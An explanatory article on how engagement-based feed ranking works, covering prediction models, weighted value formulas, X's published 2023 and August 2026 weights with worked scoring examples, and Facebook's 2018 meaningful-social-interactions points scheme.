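# What "value" means in engagement-based content ranking, and what ranking models are trained to optimise

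## How a feed turns predicted actions into a score

A feed is the list of posts or videos that a social media app shows when someone opens it. Early feeds mostly showed items in chronological order. Large platforms now use software to estimate how likely a user is to act on each item, by liking it, replying to it or watching it to the end. The software puts the items the user is most likely to act on near the top. These recorded actions are usually called engagement, and the practice is called engagement-based ranking.

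Platforms rarely describe the purpose that way. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, says the models predict which content a user will find "most relevant and valuable". The next sentence says the same models help to select the content a user is "most likely to engage with". Value and engagement are different, but an app cannot record whether a post did someone any good. It therefore uses engagement, such as a tap or the seconds before a swipe, as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for value.

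### From inventory to feed

The big platforms build their feeds in much the same way, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Two first-hand accounts support him. Facebook published *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm* in 2021, and X released notes with its code in May 2026.

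The system starts by gathering candidate posts. Facebook took every undeleted post that a user's friends, groups and pages had shared since the last login, and added older posts that the user had never scrolled down to. This averaged more than 1,000 posts per person per day. A large model could not score them all quickly enough, so a lightweight model first narrowed them to about 500. X also searches posts from accounts that the user does not follow. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. X then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

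For each remaining candidate, a larger model makes action predictions, which are estimates of the probability that the user will take a particular action on the item. X lists fifteen actions. Most are positive (such as like, reply, repost and follow the author), and four are negative: "not interested", mute, block and report. The model bases its estimates overwhelmingly on past behaviour. Narayanan summarises the method as asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. X has gone furthest in relying on past behaviour. Its engineers say they removed every hand-built feature and now use a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which takes the user's engagement history as its input.

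A short formula then merges the predictions into one score per item, and the system sorts the items by score. The system then reorders some items. Facebook's last pass broke up runs of the same type of content, such as several videos in a row. X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the list, and its final filter removes spam and gore.

Finally, the app logs what the user does with each item, and engineers retrain the model on the new records. These records are biased because they cover only the items that an earlier version of the system displayed, in the order it ranked them. If someone engages with the first, third and sixth of ten posts, the pattern partly reflects their taste and partly reflects the habit of paying more attention to the top of a list. Engineers have to separate the two effects before the model can learn about taste from the records.

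### Four places where an aim can sit

The question of what a feed "optimises" can have four different correct answers. Companies divide the work differently, but the usual arrangement is as follows.

| Where the aim sits | Example | Who sets it | How often it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated purpose | "We show people what is valuable to them" | Executives and communications staff | Over years |
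| Launch metric | Change in daily users during a randomised test | Product and data-science leads | With team goals |
| Value formula | 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply) | Ranking engineers | Often, sometimes within weeks |
| Training objective | Prediction error on logged likes | Machine-learning engineers | The error measure rarely; the model's parameters at every retraining |

After a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) described a similar hierarchy in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They distinguish company-wide goals, team goals that run over 6 to 12 months, the metrics that decide a launch after one or two weeks of testing, and the quantities inside the ranking formula. Their list divides business goals more finely than the table does, but it leaves out public statements and the error measure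 used to train the prediction models.

The four change at very different speeds. In 2021 Facebook said its aim was to create "long-term value" for people, and Meta's wording in 2026 is almost the same. But platforms adjust their weights frequently, as Narayanan observed in another 2023 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and Twitter had already changed its published file once since releasing it. Platforms can change weights this quickly because the prediction model stays the same. According to *System Overview*, a set of lecture notes on X's 2026 code, the company can favour replies over likes without retraining anything.

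### What the prediction model learns

A training objective is the mathematical quantity that engineers adjust a model's parameters to minimise or maximise. For a model that predicts yes-or-no actions the standard choice is cross-entropy loss. Let y be 1 if the user liked the item and 0 if not, and let p be the probability of a like that the model gave beforehand. The loss for that one showing is

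loss = −y · log(p) − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

and training minimises its average over all logged showings, which is how Data 100, an introductory data-science course, writes it. Only one half of the expression is ever active. If the user liked the item, the loss is −log(p), which is near zero when p was near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. If the user did not, the loss is −log(1 − p), and confident predictions of a like cost the most.

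Suppose the log contains 100 showings that give the model identical inputs, and 2 of them drew a like. The model has to give all 100 the same predicted probability of a like, p, so the average loss is −0.02 · log(p) − 0.98 · log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.102 at p = 0.01, 0.098 at p = 0.02, 0.110 at p = 0.05 and 0.149 at p = 0.10. The minimum is at exactly p = 0.02, where the derivative, −0.02/p + 0.98/(1 − p), is zero.

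That calculation uses no weights. If the ranking team made a like worth forty times as much, or nothing at all, the best prediction would still be 0.02. Even multiplying the like loss itself by forty would leave the minimum where it is. In a network that predicts many actions at once, such a multiplier would make the network fit likes more closely and the other actions less closely, which would change how accurate the estimates are but not what they estimate. The model learns how often people act, and the loss doesn't measure whether they were right to act or were glad of it afterwards. This argument doesn't apply to systems trained on the combined score itself, which some companies, including Netflix and Kuaishou, have used.

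Predictions are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, among all the showings given a 0.02 probability of a like, about 2 in 100 draw one. Calibration matters because a model that overestimates replies by a factor of two has the same effect on the feed as a correct model with the weight on replies doubled. A calibration error can therefore change how much an action counts in the ranking without anyone having decided to change it.

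Some judgements of value enter before the formula. Someone has to choose which actions to predict, since an action without a prediction cannot receive a weight, and which cut-offs to use. AlgoMaster, a teaching site for engineers, counts a "long dwell" from three seconds on screen, and a threshold of thirty seconds would produce different labels from the same behaviour. Once those choices are fixed, though, the model is trained only to estimate how often each action occurs.

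### The value formula

The rule that merges the predictions is nearly always a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · P(action 1) + w₂ · P(action 2) + … + wₖ · P(action k)

Facebook's 2021 account and X's 2026 notes both give this formula, with different letters. It can be read as an expected value. If a reply is worth ten points and a like is worth one, the score is the average number of points an item will earn each time it is shown. The probabilities come from data, but the points reflect a judgement about value.

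Two invented posts show how much hangs on them. Post A is pleasant, and post B starts arguments.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score if like = 1, reply = 1 | Score if like = 1, reply = 10 | Score if like = 1, reply = 10, report = −100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The top-ranked post changes twice, although the predictions stay the same. Even perfectly calibrated predictions for both posts would not determine which one deserves the top slot.

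Weights alone don't show how much each action affects the score. As Facebook pointed out, the linear form has the advantage that an action the user hardly ever takes automatically has little effect, because its probability is close to zero. A rare action therefore needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect. If users report one in every 10,000 posts they are shown, a weight of −200 on reports only just cancels a weight of 1 on a like with a probability of 0.02. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that copying a link counts forty times as much as a like in X's August 2026 weights. That ratio compares one link copy with one like, so it is a poor measure of how much link-copying shapes the feed.

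Facebook surveyed people about which interactions they found meaningful or worth their time, and weighted the predictions accordingly. It also let weights differ between people, since some express themselves through likes and others through comments. Many platforms would rather use the weights that keep the most users over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues describe finding them as an unsolved statistical problem. Each set of weights needs a large, long experiment, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. Existing usage data is far more plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways that also affect whether they come back, and no one has a credible method for removing that difference. Production formulas often also include hundreds of extra terms and context-dependent adjustments, and people ultimately choose the weights.

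### What each signal can miss

Feeds have traditionally based their scores on deliberate actions such as likes, comments, shares and follows. Platform staff at the 2024 workshop broadly agreed that actions that take more effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, matter more for retention (the share of users who come back after a set period) than those that take little. But deliberate actions are ambiguous. Someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at an awards ceremony may like the celebrity, the ceremony or the dress, and someone who replies may be furious. Participants also reported that sharing in particular tends to go with low-quality material, especially when an item has passed through a long chain of reshares. Deliberate actions are also scarce. Narayanan put the engagement rate for recommended posts at below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

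Passive attention, meaning seconds of viewing or time spent with a post on screen, solves the scarcity problem because almost every showing produces some. Narayanan objects that it captures reflexes, as when a TikTok user swipes past a doctor recommending a flu shot because she doesn't look like a stereotypical doctor, and lingers on an angry video that the user later regrets watching. Designers decide how much a feed relies on attention or on actions, and two feeds based on engagement can feel very different as a result. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, argues that people tend to end intense experiences sooner, so a platform such as YouTube that maximises viewing time also tends to recommend calmer material.

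Negative feedback (hiding, muting, blocking and reporting) is informative but rare. A 2022 Facebook analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, found that adding a prediction of such feedback to the ranking raised a "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. It also found that people use negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Most people who dislike a post scroll on, leaving much the same log as if they had felt nothing. Some people also report or block accounts to push down a rival, so platforms have capped how much such signals count.

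Surveys are the most direct way to find out what users value. Companies randomly choose which users to survey and which displayed items to ask about, which avoids the bias towards heavy users found in likes and shares. But a platform gets answers for only a small fraction of what it displays, so it has to predict the rest. One company at the workshop said the correlation between its predictions and real answers was typically about 0.2, which means the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Users also often answer significantly differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others, and on five-point scales hardly anyone chooses a score below four. Despite these problems, Facebook has built ranking models on survey answers for Reels and other products.

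Return visits matter most directly to the business, and they reflect a choice that isn't an immediate reaction to any single post. But they are nearly useless for scoring individual posts. A user who comes back on Thursday saw hundreds of items on Wednesday, and the platform can't tell from its records which of them led to the return. People also return out of habit or because their friends are there. Platforms therefore use return visits mainly to judge changes to the ranking as a whole.

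### How a platform decides that a change worked

The standard way to evaluate a ranking change is a randomised test, or A/B test. The company gives the new ranking to a random group of users, leaves everyone else on the old one, and compares the groups. It decides whether to keep the change based on a measurement called the launch metric.

By this standard, engagement-based ranking does well. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the comparison group had the full production ranking, with its quality filters and other terms, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of predicted engagement. Time spent also measures use, and people can use a feed a great deal without valuing it.

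A ranking change can raise activity in a short test and lower it in a long one. Facebook once removed several quality terms, including a penalty on clickbait, from the ranking of a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years it was less active than everyone else. A team that tested the same change for only two weeks would probably have judged it a success and dropped the quality terms.

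Satisfaction is hard to use as a launch metric because most ranking changes shift satisfaction surveys too little for a test to detect, even with very large samples. According to one internal Facebook document, such measures are "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Clicks and daily visits change measurably within days, so teams decide launches on activity by default, including teams that would rather use something else.

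A company can also reject a change intended to increase value because it worsens a launch metric. According to Narayanan, in early 2021 Facebook trained a model on survey answers to recognise posts that people considered "bad for the world", and used it to rank those posts lower. The first version reduced objectionable content, but people also opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

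Even an A/B test that ran for years would miss some effects, because A/B testing relies on the assumption that how the company treats one user does not affect another. If a ranking change damages an election or a local newspaper, the damage affects both groups and people who have never installed the app, so the difference between the groups can be close to zero even if the harm is large.

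## X: a published formula and its weights

Most of what outsiders know about the weights in value formulas comes from X, formerly Twitter, which published its ranking weights in 2023 and a new set in August 2026. No other large platform has released its weights. Readers can use them to calculate a post's score by hand and see what the formula favours. The weights are also easy to misread, and much of the commentary on the August 2026 set did so.

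### The releases

On March 31, 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company published its recommendation code on GitHub. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, each weight in the main code had a placeholder of zero and a permitted range from −10,000 to 10,000, and engineers could change the live values without deploying new code. Twitter published the actual values in a separate documentation file. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, credits Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, with finding the file. Allen remarked that the weights' emphasis on replies closely resembled Facebook's formula for "meaningful social interactions".

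Messing wrote within days of the release that a reply was worth 27 retweets, but in the April 2023 version of the file, a reply is worth 27 likes or 13.5 retweets. Twitter edited the file once soon after the release, so Messing may have read the earlier version, or he may have mixed up likes and retweets. Musk had pledged to keep the code current, but when X released its next version in 2026, Social Media Today reported that the company had never done so.

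By then X had replaced its 2023 ranking model, a neural network with about 48 million parameters, with Phoenix. Phoenix is a transformer that X adapted from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released openly. On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish the new code within seven days and to do so again every four weeks. X published it on January 20, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). An update on May 15 added a small trained model that anyone could run, but Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* noted that X was still withholding the exact weights.

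X released them on Thursday, August 13. The release also included the model's configuration and the content filters, and made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A September release added code for training a small version of Phoenix on synthetic data, according to Partridge (2026), in *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026*. His guide, updated in October, mentions no later change to the weights. This is weak evidence that they are unchanged, because Partridge also overlooks the August weights and says that X has published no table for 2026.

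### The two sets of weights

The 2023 figures below are Partridge's, from Twitter's April file. The August 2026 figures come from the fullest published list, in *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent AI-assisted reading of the code, matches that list wherever the two overlap. So does a Business Insider analysis that Social Media Today summarised, apart from rounding. A dash means the list has no such entry.

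| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the post's link | – | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply, and the author engages with the reply | 75 | – |
| Quote the post | – | 5 |
| Share by direct message | – | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Share by another route | – | 2 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open the author's profile | – | 0 |
| Open the profile, then like or reply | 12 | – |
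| Open the conversation, then like or reply | 11 | – |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | – |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 | – |
| Time on the post, per second | – | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (with mute and block) | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −74 (with "not interested" and block) | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74 (with "not interested" and mute) | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

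The August list also has a few small positive weights, such as 0.4 for a click and 0.05 for expanding a photo.

A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like in 2023 and now counts ten times as much. X has also removed the very large bonus for replies that the author engages with. The company has replaced the model and added several kinds of sharing to the sum, and people may be replying at a different rate. Any of these could justify a new weight, so the change doesn't show that X cares less about conversation.

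The August formula also counts the time a user is predicted to spend looking at a post. In his 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of this measure from Twitter's formula. Each predicted second now has a weight of 0.004, so ten seconds add 0.04 to the score, as much as an 8% chance of a like. The true contribution may differ because, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions, it depends on how the model scales its time predictions.

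X's May notes listed fifteen predicted actions, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty in the August code. Some of these predictions have no effect on the ranking. For example, Phoenix predicts the probability that the viewer will open the author's profile, but the formula gives it a weight of zero.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The formula applies its weights to probabilities predicted separately for each viewer, not to counts of past likes or reports. Many people misread this after the August release and repeated the claim that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, the sizes of the report and like weights.

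If the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, the like term adds 0.05 to the post's score for that viewer. A predicted 1 in 4,680 chance that the viewer will report the post cancels this, since 234/4,680 is 0.05. Even a small predicted chance of a report is therefore enough to push the post down that viewer's feed. But when a different user actually reports the post, the formula subtracts nothing from its score for any viewer.

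That report can still matter, because it joins the records on which X retrains the model and because moderation systems outside the formula may respond to it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* therefore does not claim that organised reporting campaigns have no effect. Likes that a post has already received can also affect its ranking indirectly. Messing noted that the 2023 model took early engagement with a tweet as an input, and that this input soon outweighed all the model's other information about the tweet.

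The weights also correct for rarity. In a comment beside them, X's engineers explain that each number reflects both how much the company values an action and how often people take it. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that engineers set each weight by the rule

weight = value / usual rate

where the usual rate is the share of showings that lead to the action. An action's contribution to the score is then its value multiplied by P(action)/usual rate, or how much likelier than normal the action is for this viewer and this post. Under this rule, the value of copying a link relative to a like would be 40 × (rate of copying / rate of liking). If people copy links one-fortieth as often as they like posts, X values the two equally. If they copy links one four-hundredth as often, X values a copied link at a tenth of a like.

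X hasn't said that it uses this rule, and real weights probably involve more guesswork. But the arithmetic shows that a ratio of 40 is compatible with X valuing a copied link more than a like, as much as a like, or much less. Foreground Digital quotes the comment about rarity but still advises readers that making posts people forward is "the whole game", which the weights alone can't establish. Blocking an author has a smaller penalty than muting one, although blocking seems more hostile, and explaining why would require X's data on how often users take each action.

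### Scoring a pleasant post and a quarrel

The table uses the August weights to score two invented posts, ignoring later adjustments. Post A is a pleasant update. Post B is a quarrel that gets fewer likes and more replies than post A, and viewers are twice as likely to press "not interested" on it. The last column shows post A's score if its author and the viewer follow each other, in which case X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20.

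| | Post A | Post B | Post A, from a mutual follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.0500 | 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.0150 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.0500 |
| Reply | 5 × 0.005 = 0.0250 | 5 × 0.03 = 0.1500 | 20 × 0.005 = 0.1000 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 × 0.0005 = −0.0216 | −43.2 × 0.001 = −0.0432 | −43.2 × 0.0005 = −0.0216 |
| **Score** | **0.0534** | **0.1218** | **0.1284** |

Of the two strangers' posts, B, the quarrel, scores much higher, and replies account for nearly all of its score. The penalty for "not interested" is large, but the probability of that response to B would have to be about 0.0026, more than two and a half times the figure in the table, to bring its score down to A's. The 2023 weights for the same three actions would have favoured B even more, giving it 0.346 against 0.0805 for A.

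The higher reply weight puts the friend's pleasant post narrowly ahead. But if the quarrel also comes from a mutual follow, its reply term rises to 0.60 and its score to 0.5718, more than four times A's. The boost helps friends' posts compete with strangers' posts, but among friends' posts it adds most to the one most likely to draw a reply, whether friendly or furious.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes how X then adjusts the scores. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. This would lower the stranger's quarrel to 0.091, still above the pleasant post in the first column. Replies and reposts by followed accounts get the same discount. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and the share never falls below 25%. If a post's total is negative, X maps it to a narrow range just above zero, below every other post. X can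 also move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place to give new authors some exposure.

### Do people reply to what they value?

The quarrel ranks higher in this example because people were assumed to reply to it more. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence on what real users reply to and whether X's ranking promotes posts that fit the values those users say they hold.

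Researchers recruited 715 active American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and security, and installed a browser extension that recorded two feeds. The Following feed showed posts from the accounts the participant followed, and the For You feed showed which of those posts X had promoted. A language model fine-tuned on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed, and a regression estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of promotion.

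The researchers compared these results with each participant's own ranking of the values, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The values in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with participants' own values (0.302), with no difference between the parties. The values that X promoted correlated weakly and negatively with participants' own (−0.150). X favoured posts expressing obedience to rules, security and tradition, and held back posts expressing care for other people or for nature.

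The browser extension also logged what participants did over the next 24 hours. The correlations with their own values were as follows.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values that X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Replies didn't follow this pattern, and among Democrats they leaned slightly towards posts that went against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but Epstein and colleagues point out that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They propose a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that go against their values, the model predicts more such replies, and the ranking system shows them more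 such posts.

The evidence for the promotion pattern is much better than the evidence for the loop. A preregistered replication again found a clear difference between the parties, with −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The data on replies come from only 961 actions by 149 people whose posts had value labels, and about 65 of those actions would be replies if the 6.8% share holds within that set. The ratio of 27 comes from the 2023 file, and X hasn't published the weights it was using in autumn 2024. Replies also don't explain the size of the effect by themselves. For Democrats, the promoted values were further from their own than the values in the posts they replied to were, and their likes and reposts should have moved the model's rankings in the other direction. Other users' activity may explain some of the gap, since the study also found that posts popular across the platform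 expressed values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'.

Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their analysis also excludes posts from accounts that participants didn't follow. A randomised study of Twitter's 2023 timeline, discussed in a later section, allows firmer conclusions about the effects of the ranking itself.

Press accounts made claims that the data don't support. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the correlations for likes and reposts are in the opposite direction. The word "ragebait" also comes from this coverage. The researchers measured the values that posts expressed, and a post can express a value users disagree with without trying to anger anyone.

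### The reply predictor and the "15x boost"

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported the suspicion about replies when he responded to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the largest contributor to ragebait "was the reply predictor" and that X had known angry replies were leading people to see more of the same. He said this was no longer true because X had given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" the month before, which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

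Bier had announced the change on July 13, while still in the job. He called it a "small tweak", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). He said the ranking had been missing data on mutual follows, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt like a "battleground" of strangers.

The published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it 20, a fourfold boost rather than a fifteenfold one. Bier most likely remembered the number 15 and described an addition as a multiplication, though X could also have changed the setting between July and the August release. The bonus applies only to original posts by mutual follows, and it multiplies only the predicted chance of a reply, so such a post gains almost nothing if a reply is unlikely.

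His claim that the problem is over is harder to check. He gave no definition of ragebait and no data, and the participants in the study used X almost two years before the change. The code shows that the fix would leave a stranger's quarrel with the same score and move friends' posts above it. That could remove a lot of ragebait from a feed with plenty of friends' posts to draw on, but it would do very little for someone with few mutual follows.

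People do reply to posts that make them angry, so nothing in Bier's account suggests that the predictor was inaccurate. The boost changed only how much a correct prediction counted, depending on who wrote the post.

### What X calls relevance

In 2023 Twitter said it aimed to deliver "the best of what's happening in the world right now". In October 2025 Musk promised that Grok would match people with "content they're most likely to find interesting". In its 2026 notes, X describes finding content "relevant to you" and calls the weighted sum of predicted actions the "final relevance score".

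The model estimates none of these things directly, but there is some reason to call the weighted total relevance. People copy links to posts they think a friend should see, and the negative weights remove some of what they dislike. But the study by Epstein and colleagues suggests that at least one of the heavily weighted actions is a poor guide to what people value, and Bier conceded much the same. X sometimes places a survey in the twelfth slot of the feed, but none of the weights that Foreground Digital lists applies to a survey answer.

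Twitter's 2023 formula also multiplied the scores of posts by subscribers to its paid tier, doubling them for people who didn't follow the author and quadrupling them for people who did, although an author's subscription doesn't indicate whether a given reader will value the post. Narayanan warned against reading the multiplier as a two- to fourfold gain in reach, since reach depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts. Partridge reports that the scheduling company Buffer later found that subscribers' posts reached about ten times as many people as free accounts' posts. We can't tell from the code how much of that gap comes from ranking and how much from the kind of people who pay.

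X's August 2026 release contains a list of hand-written weights, followed by hand-set discounts and floors. In describing the new system, X emphasises how much the model learns on its own, and Musk said in October 2025 that the company aimed to delete all heuristics, meaning hand-written rules, within four to six weeks.

### What remains undisclosed

X hasn't explained how its staff chose those numbers. The comment in the code lists value and rarity as considerations, but doesn't include how often each action occurs or how the company measures value. Outsiders can see that a reply has a weight of 5, but not whether X tested other weights, such as 3 or 8, or what results would have led it to choose one of them.

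X has also not published its training data. In 2023 Twitter withheld its data and trained models to protect users' privacy, and in 2026 X released a miniature model and then training code that runs on synthetic data. Narayanan argued that missing data matter more than any missing code, because two algorithms trained on the same data tend to behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. A model trained on synthetic data would reproduce the patterns in that data, so it couldn't show what X has learned about when real people reply.

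X also withholds the prompts for the classifiers that label posts as spam, adult or violent content, according to Partridge. A new settings page lets people who have posted at least ten times in the past month see which labels X has put on their accounts and posts. Several Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code is the code that runs the feed. Messing saw no sign in 2023 that the released files were inauthentic, but that is much weaker assurance than a test on the live system.

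The releases contain little information about how X decides that a ranking change has succeeded. Twitter had historically used its testing system to decide whether to launch a product. Messing found in the 2023 code that this system tracked measurements of Musk's own experience on the site and how changes affected lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter deleted that part of the public code within days of releasing it.

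## Facebook: meaningful social interactions

Facebook keeps its weights private, but outsiders know more about how its staff chose them than about how X's staff chose theirs. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress and journalists access to more than 1,300 internal documents. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues have since published many of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. The documents cover the surveys behind one set of weights, tests of later changes, and arguments among staff about which changes to keep.

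### The announcement and the decline behind it

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave his product teams a new goal. Until then they had tried to show each user relevant posts, and he now wanted them to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. He cited research that found passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. As Hagey and Horwitz recount in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), he expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but the remaining time to be "more valuable".

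Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, Facebook's main feed, described the ranking change the same day in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). He wrote that the system would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. His examples included a friend asking for travel recommendations and a news article that prompted a lot of discussion. He warned that Pages, the accounts of businesses and publishers, would lose reach, and that Pages whose posts drew few comments could lose the most. Publishers could therefore protect their reach by getting people to comment on their posts.

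Another, less public reason was that Facebook staff feared users would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. A data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts by ordinary people. The two motives are compatible if people leave apps that are bad for them, as one employee argued in an internal training video.

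Inverse attributes a drop of about 50 million hours a day in time spent on Facebook to the company's decision, in the last quarter of 2017, to show fewer viral videos. Press coverage sometimes attributes the drop to the January change instead, and Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut time spent by roughly 5%. That figure can't measure the effect of the new ranking, because the decision about videos came earlier.

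### How Facebook turned "meaningful" into points

Facebook called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Staff had a little over a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes the internal note explaining how they did it.

In a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many also put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

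Staff also predicted how many more posts people would write if they got more feedback, using experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual. The points for an interaction were therefore based partly on how much it meant to people and partly on how much it encouraged further posting, which Facebook wanted for business reasons.

The values for the first half of 2018 were as follows.

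| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Response to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz; 5 or 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Photos and videos could also make a message or reshare significant. Shorter comments got fewer points, but *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that until autumn 2020 even a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes. After assigning the points, Facebook multiplied them by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

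Under these rules, a comment saying "Happy birthday, Grandma" earns fewer points than one saying "You are an idiot and a liar" if the same two people are involved. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys seemed limited because the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

The weights also fit poorly with the main survey finding. The type of interaction could change the points by a factor of 30, but closeness by a factor of only about three, assuming friends had a multiplier of 1. A long comment from a stranger was worth 9 points, the same as nine likes from friends. Facebook may have been correcting for the rarity of comments compared with likes, as X does. But a system that followed the survey closely would have given more weight to who was interacting.

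The points apply to interactions that have already happened, so Facebook could add them up across all users and set the total as a target. It ranked posts using predictions of the same interactions. Facebook therefore used MSI both to rank posts and as one of the measures of how well the ranking worked. If the points gave arguments too much weight, a test that counted the same points would tend to do so too.

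### More activity, angrier posts

Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that total time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz describes a November 2019 research note that lists revenue and time spent looking at News Feed among the gains. Both accounts could be correct if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook.

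Facebook relied less on MSI where it reduced use of the platform. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India and concluded that recommending more video could make up the loss. By the end of September, Facebook was using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. The well-being research gave no obvious reason to treat these countries differently. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase "sessions", the number of times people opened Facebook.

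In user surveys in summer 2018, many people said the quality of their feeds had declined. Facebook did find that people considered posts from close connections more trustworthy and more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, as Zuckerberg had hoped. But its researchers concluded that the harm from the weight on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. They wrote in memos that misinformation and violent content were far too common among reshares.

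Publishers noticed that divisive posts were doing well. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so Peretti had an interest in how it ranked posts. But that November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. This doesn't show that the negative comments caused the clicks, since a provocative headline can attract both, but it still meant that publishers could get more clicks by being provocative.

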